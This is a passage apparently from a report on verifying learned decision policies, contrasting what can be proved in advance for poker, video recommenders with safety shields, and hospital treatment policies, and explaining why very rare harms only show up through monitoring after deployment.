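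| Open to monitoring only | Very rare harms and changes in the patient population | Preference shift and effects on well-being | Changes in a particular opponent's play |

Poker allows the strongest proofs because the rules are known and the worst opponent is well defined. An exact calculation of exploitability covers every possible opponent, so it doesn't matter how rarely a real opponent makes a particular move. That calculation is still too large for full no-limit poker.

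A video site can prove that a shield keeps its recommender from ever showing a video on a banned list, but the shield will still let through a harmful video that the site has labelled harmless. Checking the recommender's network directly is harder, because its choices depend on a user's whole history. Marzari and colleagues describe verifying such policies, and the transformer networks that often process long histories, as open problems.

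A hospital can enforce dose limits from the first day and may be able to guarantee a minimum average outcome after a randomised trial. Very rare harms will appear only once the policy is in use. If a policy causes a particular harm in one patient in 1,000, the hospital has to treat about 3,000 patients to have a 95 percent chance of seeing it at least once. It may need many more to recognise that the policy was the cause, because patients this sick often have complications under any treatment.
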